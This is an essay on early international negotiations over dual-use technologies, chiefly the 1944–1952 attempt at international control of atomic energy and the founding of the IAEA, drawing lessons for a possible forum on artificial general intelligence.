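# Early international talks on dual-use technologies, and what they imply for a forum on artificial general intelligence

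## What counts as an early dialogue, and how to judge one

Several times since the 1940s, governments or scientists have opened international talks about a powerful technology while it was still new, rare or unfinished. Diplomats discussed the control of atomic energy when only one country had the bomb, and rules for outer space when satellites were new. Biologists met to discuss gene-splicing before any company sold a product made with it. Later talks dealt with cyber operations, autonomous weapons and advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these talks led to treaties or lasting institutions, while others ran for years with little agreement.

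In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) notes that Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, has suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate founded in 1957. The history of early talks on other technologies can help us judge whether such a body could do any good before the most advanced AI exists.

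### Dual-use technology, AGI and superintelligence

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. The term comes from export control and nuclear non-proliferation, and Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, thinks it fits AI badly. The term implies a decent main purpose and a harmful side use, whereas a state that builds an AI system for its intelligence service designs it for secret, strategic use from the start. This is a fair point about how such systems originate, but it matters less for diplomacy because Max also expects commercial advances to reach state programmes through hiring, reverse engineering and espionage.

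A bigger difficulty is the breadth of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports the common objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Anyone who convenes talks on AI must therefore first decide which kinds of AI they will cover.

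The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), taken here to mean AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Caporal in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats such company definitions as political instruments, because they help determine when partners, regulators or investors may demand proof of what a model can do. Academics have tried to avoid this problem by borrowing from psychology. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt psychologists' tests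 of human abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists that approach among several in common use, and concludes that much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive comes from differences in how people define it.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, did name a standard in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defined AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that can be done on a computer, and concluded that a newer model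 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic "almost" met that standard. More evidence will probably not end the argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute over "sparks" of general intelligence in an earlier model, in which researchers largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

The choice of definition has serious consequences for a forum's timing and for who must attend. If Huang is right, a forum that opens next year is already late, and its subject is a product already on sale. If Mollick is right, there is still a little time. An economic definition covers companies that sell AI services but could miss a military laboratory whose system generates no sales.

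The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a bill before the US Congress that would cover any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. An inspector with access to the right records could count those operations, which nobody can do with "most cognitive tasks". But the count measures compute, the hardware and processing power used to train and run a model, which is only a proxy for ability. The bill separately defines superintelligence as AI that either surpasses human cognition in most fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A narrow system for designing pathogens might meet the second test without coming close to the first.

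A forum could avoid the word AGI by naming a specific event instead. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published at the end of November 2026. Amodei wants law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding and the successor then does the same. He says this does not exist yet but could soon. On his account, a forum about this event would still be early, whatever one thinks of GPT-6 Astra.

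"Superintelligence" is worse, because it now has two meanings. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that it was already a term of art. In that older sense, it means AI well beyond human ability. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of super intelligence. According to a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term keeps the old statutory meaning of artificial intelligence for now, so it covers ordinary chatbots. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* adds that the order binds only the executive branch. Two delegations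 could therefore discuss "super intelligence" while one means chatbots and the other means AI well beyond human ability.

A pre-emptive forum is a standing international body, not a single conference, that begins discussing a technology before its most dangerous form exists. Milder forms may already be in daily use, so a forum on AGI could still count as pre-emptive even though chatbots are widespread. Few of the historical talks both involved a standing body and began this early, so most are only partial precedents.

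### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard arguments for and against starting early both go back to David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote about the social control of technology in 1980. He argued that while a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

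*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why technologies are hard to control. A young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people manufacture it, sell it and build habits and institutions around it. Those people then have an interest in keeping it going, and they fight restrictions. Societies can still control technologies, however. Industrial democracies cut air pollution and made flying very safe, and the article also counts nuclear power as a success, though Collingridge regarded it as the worst case.

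Regulators did well where harm travelled by a route they already understood, such as a familiar pollutant from an unfamiliar factory. They also did well where a small number of competent operators built precaution into equipment and routine, and where the danger came from research rather than from products already in use. They struggled with new mechanisms of harm, with harms that depend on how people and politics react, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". AGI seems to belong to that last group, although, as with nuclear power and aviation, relatively few frontier developers (the companies or state laboratories that train the most capable models) do the most important work. The article's successes also come mainly from domestic regulation, where a government can compel a factory owner to comply, whereas international talks have no equivalent authority.

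According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions they could correct, avoid depending on a few very large installations, and resist dogmatic experts. On this view, an early forum needs to prevent irreversible choices, but it does not need to know what the harms will be. His advice would favour modest rules with a review date over a grand permanent settlement, though a critic could object that rules this easy to revise would also be easy to drop.

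Genus and Stirling take from Collingridge the idea that people can avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions, even when they lack working knowledge of the technology itself. This is about the best reason to study old negotiations with AGI in mind.

### Three meanings of "early"

Collingridge wrote about a society and its own technology. Between states, timing also depends on whether and when a rival acquires the technology. "Early" can therefore mean before the technology works, before a rival has it, or before it is widespread, and these moments can be decades apart.

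Nuclear weapons show how far apart the possible cutoffs for "early" can be. Hatz describes a group of studies on the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945, when physicists could see that a bomb was possible and some tried to prevent it. The American monopoly then lasted until the Soviet test of 1949. Nuclear weapons are still not widespread, as Vermeer counts only ten states that have ever built or acquired them. The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 came thirty years after the discovery of fission, but it was still early in the sense that it preceded widespread possession.

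The bargain changes with the stage at which states negotiate. Before a technology works, no state has an arsenal to give up, but negotiators can't describe exactly what they are banning. While one state is ahead, it has something to offer, though the others have reason to distrust the offer. Once a few states have the technology, they share an interest in keeping their number small, and the states without it are aware of that interest.

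The table places the main cases on this scale as they stood during the talks. Mirror life, in the fourth row, means hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

| Talks | Before it worked? | Before a rival had it? | Before it was widespread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy, 1944–1952 | Only the first appeals | Until 1949 | Yes |
| IAEA and test ban, 1953–1963 | No | No | Yes |
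| Outer space, 1957–1967 | Not satellites; yes for bases on the Moon | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, genome editing, mirror life | Mirror life only | State rivalry mattered little | Yes, except genome-editing tools |
| Biological weapons, treaty of 1972 | Only genetically engineered agents | No | Yes |
| Cyber operations, since 1998 | No | No | At the start |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2014 | Partly | No | At the start |
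| Advanced AI, since 2023 | Only AGI, and some dispute that | Disputed | Only AGI |

The first column of answers is nearly empty because governments have hardly ever negotiated about something that did not exist at all. When they have, they usually discussed it together with something that did exist, such as Moon bases with satellites, or engineered germs with ordinary ones. Advocates of an AGI forum therefore have little direct precedent, but these cases suggest that they could start with the AI models that already exist.

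### Four measures of success

People who call a negotiation a success often mean quite different things by it. Four measures keep them apart:

1. The forum met, and it lasted.
2. It agreed a rule.
3. The parties kept the rule.
4. The outcome differed from what would have happened anyway.

Early dialogues often succeed by one measure and fail by another. A committee can meet for twenty years without agreeing on anything. States can also agree to ban something none of them wanted and fully comply, without changing their behavior.

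Vermeer uses a narrower test, defining governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. This works for comparing regimes that are already running, but it excludes talks that never produced any controls to breach, which are the cases one most wants to count when judging early dialogue.

The last measure matters most, but people can rarely show that talks met it. The best-known evidence on nuclear weapons is a comparison with President Kennedy's prediction that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever had them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer reasonably lists this as a success, but one politician's forecast may have been too gloomy. Some states might have held back without any treaty, because of cost or because an ally protected them. Early programmes also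 had mixed effects. Atoms for Peace, the American initiative of 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, on the account Vermeer cites, but it also produced much of the machinery that later slowed it. No one can observe what would have happened without the programme. Historians can usually only look for a moment when a government had a plan, encountered the rule and changed the plan.

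A few terms recur in accounts of such talks, and most relate to one of these measures. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects, so every member has a veto. A general-purpose criterion is a treaty clause that bans a purpose rather than a list of items, so that it also covers later inventions. Verification means checking that parties keep an agreement, through inspection, monitoring or exchange of data. Without it, outsiders may not know whether the parties complied. The leading example is the IAEA's safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

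States that will not accept limits may still accept a confidence-building measure, a modest step meant to reduce mistrust without limiting arms. One example is an incident channel, which lets one government warn another directly of a serious accident or attack. Unofficial dialogue, or "track 2", brings together scientists or former officials who do not speak for their governments. Minilateral talks involve a few states with influence over the issue, rather than all states.

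### How the cases were chosen, and what that hides

Every case in the table involves a technology with both useful and harmful applications, people from more than one country, and a start that was early in at least one of the three senses. Vermeer selected cases differently. He chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and also because they differ so much from one another. The table omits the Internet and encryption because their governance grew mainly out of engineering bodies, companies and national rules. This omission biases the sample towards technologies that states thought worth a conference.

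The larger bias, which nobody can fix, is that talks that never began leave few records. If a physicist wrote to a foreign colleague and got no reply, or a foreign ministry considered a proposal and shelved it, there is no communiqué and often no file open to historians. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often early worry leads to early talks, and they very likely make that outcome look more common than it is. People also tend to remember treaties and spectacular collapses, so quiet, middling efforts drop out. Language limits the evidence further. Hatz's search, for example, covered only work in English.

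The cases are also not independent of one another. The United States and the Soviet Union were the main parties on atomic energy, the test ban, outer space and biological weapons, often within a few years and sometimes with the same diplomats. Four rounds of talks between the same two rivals, whatever their outcome, are weaker evidence about a different pair of rivals than four independent cases would be. The cases are useful for showing how a particular veto, inspection clause or scientists' meeting worked in practice, but it would be a mistake to turn them into a success rate and then into odds for an AGI forum.

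## The attempt at international control of atomic energy, 1944–1952

The first proposed talks on atomic weapons never took place, but letters, memoranda and a signed refusal document the proposal. In the autumn of 1943, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark to Britain, where officials told him about the American-British project to build an atomic bomb. Bohr thought the two governments should tell their Soviet ally about the project before it succeeded, and should start discussing how to control the bomb. He proposed this to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August.

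### Bohr's appeals

Bohr argued mainly for raising the subject of international control while the wartime allies still needed each other. In a memorandum of July 1944, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he warned that without an early agreement "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was certain that, as things stood, the alliance would not survive the peace.

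In a second memorandum, of March 1945, Bohr went further and proposed opening every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, to international control. He also suggested a standing committee of experts to follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls. This was a very early, rough sketch of a pre-emptive forum. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of this episode for people who work on AI policy, point out that Bohr's 1944 proposal gave no specifics on inspection, raw materials, existing plants or the order in which states would act.

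Roosevelt listened to Bohr sympathetically and Churchill refused him angrily, according to CERN Courier. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but by Zaidi and Dafoe's account, Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. In September 1944 the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home and signed a short note, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). In it they rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement, and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

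The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* recounts that Churchill feared what he called "the threat from the east" and wanted an Anglo-American monopoly that would win the war and then secure the peace. Roosevelt's reasons are less clear. He had promised Churchill at Quebec in 1943 that neither country would reveal the project to third parties without the other's consent, so acting on Bohr's advice without Churchill's consent would have broken his word. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, suspected that Roosevelt also liked the idea of a joint monopoly.

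Hardly anyone else took part in the decision. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he was "much disturbed" to find Roosevelt negotiating with Churchill about atomic energy after the war without the Americans who had studied the subject. Roosevelt showed the Hyde Park note to none of his advisers. After he died in April 1945, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask London for a copy because American officials had no authenticated one. Churchill sent a photograph of it with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

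### From a private memo to a United Nations commission

Bush and his colleague James Conant wrote their own memo for Stimson at the end of September 1944. They thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually estimated twenty. The Soviets first tested one in August 1949, just under five years after the memo. Bush and Conant proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the memo to Roosevelt.

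Stalin's allies gave him advance notice of the atomic bomb only once, at the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first test. President Harry Truman walked over to him without an interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about it from his spies.

After Hiroshima made the subject public, American policy changed quickly and haphazardly. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), the new secretary of state, James Byrnes, told colleagues in October that he had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation to the president, because nobody yet knew enough. By December Byrnes was in Moscow proposing such consultation himself. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the reversal to his discovery that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

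Bush had meanwhile drafted a three-stage plan. As the Department of Energy describes it, nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical knowledge and set up inspections, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peace. Byrnes's officials changed the plan so that one stage could start before the previous one had finished. In Moscow, Byrnes left out key passages on the stages, and an annoyed Truman made him put them back. Byrnes also offended France by excluding it and alienated senators by not consulting them. Even so, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

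The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The Assembly asked the Commission for proposals for exchanging basic scientific information, controlling atomic energy to keep its use peaceful, removing atomic and other weapons of mass destruction from national arsenals, and setting up safeguards by inspection and other means. The Commission had 12 members: the 11 states then on the Security Council and Canada. At Soviet insistence, it reported to the Council, where each great power had a veto.

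Five months after Hiroshima, the United States, the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next one, had agreed on a forum's membership, mandate and meeting place. This was a fair achievement, but membership required very little of the Soviet Union, and no one had yet specified what each country would have to give up.

### Three plans

The American proposal began with a panel of five consultants. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, and managers from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The panel worked for seven weeks under David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, and reported to a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. Its plan appeared in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues) and is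 usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The panel thought a ban enforced only by inspectors would fail. If states could run their own uranium plants, an inspector would have to work out whether a given plant was meant for electricity or for bombs. The panel therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own every uranium mine and do all the dangerous work itself. Any other uranium mine or separation plant would then be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The panel also hoped that an organisation doing research would attract better engineers than an inspectorate would, and that these engineers would notice evasion during their ordinary work.

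The plan relied on control of a physical material. Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein explaining that without raw uranium, "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb". The plan also relied on the panel's mistaken hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by adding a different isotope that made it useless for weapons, which would have let states run power stations safely by themselves. The panel admitted that a skilled effort could reverse this, and other scientists soon attacked the idea. Denaturing has not worked out since, so safe and dangerous activities were never as easy to separate as the plan required.

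The most original part of the plan covered what would happen if international control collapsed. The authority could never defend a plant against the country around it, so the panel wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among states in a "strategic balance". A government that seized the plants on its soil would alert the other states, which could then seize the plants on theirs.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the panel, so he rewrote its proposal and presented his version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). The three plans differed on nearly every important point.

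| Feature | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | International authority does all dangerous work | Same authority with a smaller role, plus penalties | Treaty bans the weapon |
| Mines and refineries | Authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | States keep them |
| Plants that could make bomb material | Authority owns them and spreads them among states | Authority owns or manages them | States keep them for peaceful use |
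| New bombs | United States stops at an unspecified stage | United States stops once controls and penalties work | All stop under the treaty |
| Existing bombs | Fate left vague | United States disposes of them once controls and penalties work | Owners destroy them within three months |
| Checking | Survey of raw materials, then mostly the authority's own staff at work | Survey of Soviet resources first, then licensing and inspection | A committee under the Security Council |
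| Punishment | Left mainly to other states, once warned | Swift and certain, with no veto | National laws within six months; Council action subject to veto |

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought this was a waste. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, even by going to war, and no UN vote would stop them. That seems strategically right, but Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto question was vital that he could hardly give way on it.

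The veto also mattered to the Soviets because the United States and its friends had a comfortable majority in the United Nations. The Soviet physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn advised that any control body would in practice probably be American. Gromyko later denied that he wanted only national courts to punish offenders. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated" and said the Security Council could impose sanctions. But his own government could have vetoed any sanctions against itself. According to the press report *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that states had previously banned poisoned wells and certain explosive projectiles, and that the bans had failed.

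### The problem of stages

Even if both governments had sincerely wanted a world without national atomic weapons, one of them already had bombs, and any order of steps toward that world would have left one side or the other exposed for a time.

Baruch stated the order of steps explicitly, and Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, reported his words home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. An adequate control system had to be working first, with punishments in place. Only then would the manufacture of bombs stop, the United States dispose of its existing ones, and the authority receive the full know-how. Neither Baruch nor the earlier panel set dates. The table below follows Baruch's order and adds detail from the panel's report.

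| Step | What the United States reveals or gives up | What the Soviet Union reveals or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks in the Commission | Some secret theory, enough to judge the plan | Nothing in particular |
| 2. Survey of raw materials | Data on its own ores, and more of its science | Where its uranium and thorium are, and how much it has; access for foreign surveyors |
| 3. Authority takes over dangerous plants | Industrial know-how, and legal ownership of plants that stay on American soil | Its own bomb programme, and its secrecy |
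| 4. Controls and penalties work | Bomb production, the bombs themselves, and the know-how for making them | Nothing further |

If the deal had broken down after the second step, the United States would still have had its bombs, factories and experienced staff. It would have given away some theory, which Acheson's committee thought might save a well-equipped rival up to one year in five. The Soviet Union would have shown a hostile power what it had and where. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their ore, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

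The Soviets also could not have undone the disclosure of their atomic sites, since even if they reoccupied a factory, their rivals would still know where the mines were. Some American generals were openly arguing for a preventive strike in these years, and the United States could have used a survey of those sites to choose targets.

A breakdown after the third step would have been little better for Moscow. The American plants would have had a new legal owner, but they would still have been in Tennessee and Washington state, behind at most a token international guard. There might by then have been some plants on Soviet soil, but the bombs would still have been American. Oppenheimer and his colleagues acknowledged this advantage, writing that if the effort collapsed midway, the United States "will at all times be in a favorable position". They presumably meant to reassure Congress, but the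 State Department had published the report, so people in Moscow could read it too.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a hidden American veto. Baruch usually gets the blame for it, which is only partly fair. The panel before him had also made control of raw materials the authority's first task and allowed the United States to go on making bombs, leaving the timing of the halt for later. *Pravda* asked why Baruch's version let production continue for most of the transition. No American plan included an early halt, which might have been a useful offer because it would have given the Soviets something at the second step, when they were being asked for the most.

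The Americans also had something to hide. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that assumed 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. An honest exchange of information would have revealed that the American monopoly amounted to only a few bombs. It might also have exposed Groves's secret campaign to buy up the world's good uranium ore.

Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite fault. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had tested an inspection system, in return for only a Soviet promise. The Americans would still have known how to rebuild them, but they would have had no reliable way to find out whether they needed to.

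### The vote and the long ending

On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan, with ten votes in favour, none against, and abstentions by the Soviet Union and Poland. Zaidi and Dafoe's summary places this vote in the Security Council, which must be a mistake, because the count covers twelve members. That fits the Commission, but the Council had only eleven. A newspaper report from the time, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, also says that the "atomic body" adopted the document and that the Council was due to meet the next day on a separate Soviet disarmament proposal.

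In December 1946 the commission passed its report by ten votes to nothing. It needed only a majority, and the Soviet Union did not veto anything. The vote looked like a victory but changed no country's atomic programme. The report was useless without Soviet consent, because it went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and because no treaty would work without the Soviet Union in it.

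The Security Council received the report on 31 December, and in March 1947 it asked for another, noting that any agreement so far was only preliminary. In June the Soviets offered proposals that included inspection. They later complained that the Americans had demanded inspection but now considered it inadequate unless an international body also owned the raw materials. This complaint had some merit against Baruch, who had himself weakened international ownership, but less against Oppenheimer's panel, which had said from the start that inspection alone would be inadequate.

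By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. In 1948 the United States proposed suspending the Commission's work, and most members agreed. In the UN Security Council, Ukraine's delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, called this a plan to wreck the Assembly's original resolutions. That November, the Assembly declared its deep concern about the impasse. The Commission became inactive in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month, which surprised most American intelligence officers.

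In June 1950 Bohr tried once more, asking in an open letter to the United Nations for an "open world" in which countries could see each other's technical and military preparations. On 11 January 1952 the Assembly created a Disarmament Commission and dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission, which had not produced a rule in six years. The next day the Soviet delegation proposed that a ban and international controls take effect at the same moment. This was a real change from the three-month deadline of 1946, though the proposal still restricted what the control body could do inside a country. By then both sides were building arsenals. The IAEA, created later, had a much more modest job.

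### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail. One way to test this is to consider each cause in turn and ask whether the talks would still have failed without it.

The easiest change to imagine in these negotiations is replacing Baruch. He knew little about atomic matters and surrounded himself with friends who knew no more. Most historians conclude that he preferred no deal to a compromise, since he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. A more patient negotiator with the original plan would have given less offence. But that plan, like his, began with foreigners surveying Soviet ore and ended with the Americans giving up their bombs. Baruch's changes made agreement harder to reach, but reversing them probably would not have produced one.

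Stalin is a stronger candidate. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building his own bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections on Soviet territory. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. His recollection is not the best evidence, but the documents tend to support it. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes how Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

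They would still have faced a reluctant American government. A paper for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, published by the State Department, found that no realistic system of inspection and control was yet apparent. Many officials believed the United States needed the bomb to protect Europe from a larger Soviet army. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, as disputes over Turkey and a Soviet spy scandal worsened opinion of the Soviet Union. From then on, the American and Soviet governments negotiated largely for propaganda.

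Secrecy also left American officials without information they needed, even though Stalin knew about the project. Truman took office without knowing about the Hyde Park note. The Air Force could not plan properly because nobody would tell it how many bombs existed. Groves's estimate that the American monopoly would last twenty years rested partly on his attempt to corner the uranium market, which he would not discuss, so colleagues could not check his reasoning. If more officials had known how soon the monopoly would end, they might have offered more for an agreement to replace it. That would have improved the American proposals, but it would not have made Stalin more willing to accept inspectors.

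So "overdetermined" is a fairly good description of the failure in 1946, but it deserves some caution. This is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, and they had far better sources for Washington than for Moscow. Failures also tend to look inevitable once historians have listed all their causes.

### Would 1944 have been better?

Bohr's supporters can point to two real advantages of approaching the Soviet Union earlier. In 1944 nobody had a bomb, so there was no stockpile to surrender and the problem of stages was much milder, although the Americans already had a large lead in plants and skill. Stalin was also probably less committed to building a bomb then, since he accelerated his programme after his American ally destroyed two cities with a weapon it had kept secret.

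The case against approaching Stalin in 1944 is that the proposals required the openness he most disliked. Bohr wanted every major industrial and military enterprise open to international control, and Bush and Conant wanted unimpeded access. Nothing suggests that Stalin would have accepted this in 1944 if he would not in 1946. Telling him about the bomb project would also have earned little goodwill, because his spies had already reported it. For the same reason, telling him would have done less harm than Churchill feared, though Churchill had no way of knowing that.

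An early approach to the Soviets probably would not have stopped their bomb, but it would have forced the Americans to think about international control sooner. They did little serious work on it before Hiroshima, and when Stimson presented his ideas to the cabinet in September 1945, some of those present thought he wanted to hand the bomb to the Soviets. Oppenheimer's panel did its work in seven weeks, after the wartime alliance had already begun to break down. Talks in 1944, or even genuine preparation for them, would have exposed the problem of stages in time to look for a fairer sequence. Nobody made such an approach to Stalin, so the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

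### How far the comparison reaches

Zaidi and Dafoe studied all this with AI in mind, and they list the places where the comparison breaks down:

- **Ownership.** Private companies do most AI development and would probably continue whatever governments did. States paid for and controlled early nuclear technology.
- **Secrecy.** Knowledge of AI is more public and more international.
- **Spread.** AI is already a major economic technology, and entry is cheaper.
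- **Visibility of the danger.** Anyone can see how a bomb might hurt people. Accident risks from AI are subtler, depend more on theory, or sound fantastic.
- **Safety.** Bombs and reactors are not complex adaptive systems, so their accidents are probably easier to prevent.
- **Verification.** Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, and can control the supply chain with less disruption to industry.
- **Strategic value.** A state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back. AI has no obvious plateau of this kind.

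They add that the atomic talks followed a catastrophic war and the destruction of two cities, which made radical proposals respectable, and that AI may offer no such demonstration of its dangers in advance. But they thought in 2021 that the great powers had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had then, and knew more about each other.

Most items on the list suggest that AI would be harder to control than atomic energy, and the last makes a staged agreement especially difficult. A state that pauses its nuclear weapons program while its rival continues can still end up safe if it eventually builds enough weapons to retaliate. If there is no comparable level of AI capability that would keep a state safe, one that stops first and is then betrayed may never catch up, so it would want far more reassurance at the second step than Baruch offered Stalin.

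## The founding of the IAEA and the test-ban talks, 1953–1963

By 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union both had growing atomic arsenals, and American officials had stopped expecting to abolish them. The two governments distrusted each other, and by then even inspectors with full access could not have reliably worked out how much bomb material each country had already made and hidden. President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office that January, wanted a smaller first step. Over the next ten years the two governments agreed on two, an agency that promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects some of it, and a treaty that bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

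### Atoms for Peace

David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and then worked for the agency until 1976, explains in his *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that Eisenhower's initiative began as a frank speech about the arms race. The first drafts described little except catastrophe, so Eisenhower looked for something more hopeful to add. In September 1953 he thought of a shared pool of nuclear material.

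In *Atoms for Peace* (1953), his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower proposed that the countries with nuclear stockpiles each give some uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank" and allocate the material to medicine, farming and electricity. He admitted that the first deposits would be small, but said the plan could start "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to set up a worldwide inspection system. It did not require either side to reveal anything, whereas Baruch had wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before anything else.

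The Soviet government at first dismissed the idea and insisted on a ban on nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Molotov, also objected that civilian nuclear programmes would spread material suitable for bombs around the world. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, doubted this until an adviser explained that Molotov was right. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

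In May 1954 the United States told the Soviets that it would set up the agency with or without them. It had no reason to put American uranium in a bank if the Soviets contributed none, so it instead proposed a clearing house to match countries needing nuclear supplies with countries offering them.

### From eight states to twelve

Eight states began drafting a statute for the agency in Washington in early 1955. Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal were there because they produced uranium. The others were the United States, Britain and France. The eight planned to finish the text and found the agency before inviting anyone else.

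On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235, in a form too dilute for bombs. Fischer thinks this would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. The American decision to go ahead without the Soviets probably helped too, since they could expect their rivals alone to run the agency if they stayed out.

Three weeks later the United Nations opened a scientific conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. About 1,500 delegates presented more than 1,000 papers, and Soviet scientists met Western colleagues abroad for the first time since the war. Governments competed to release secrets. France even published its method for extracting plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. Afterwards only uranium enrichment and bomb construction remained secret. Many countries now wanted nuclear programmes, which made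 them more interested in the proposed agency.

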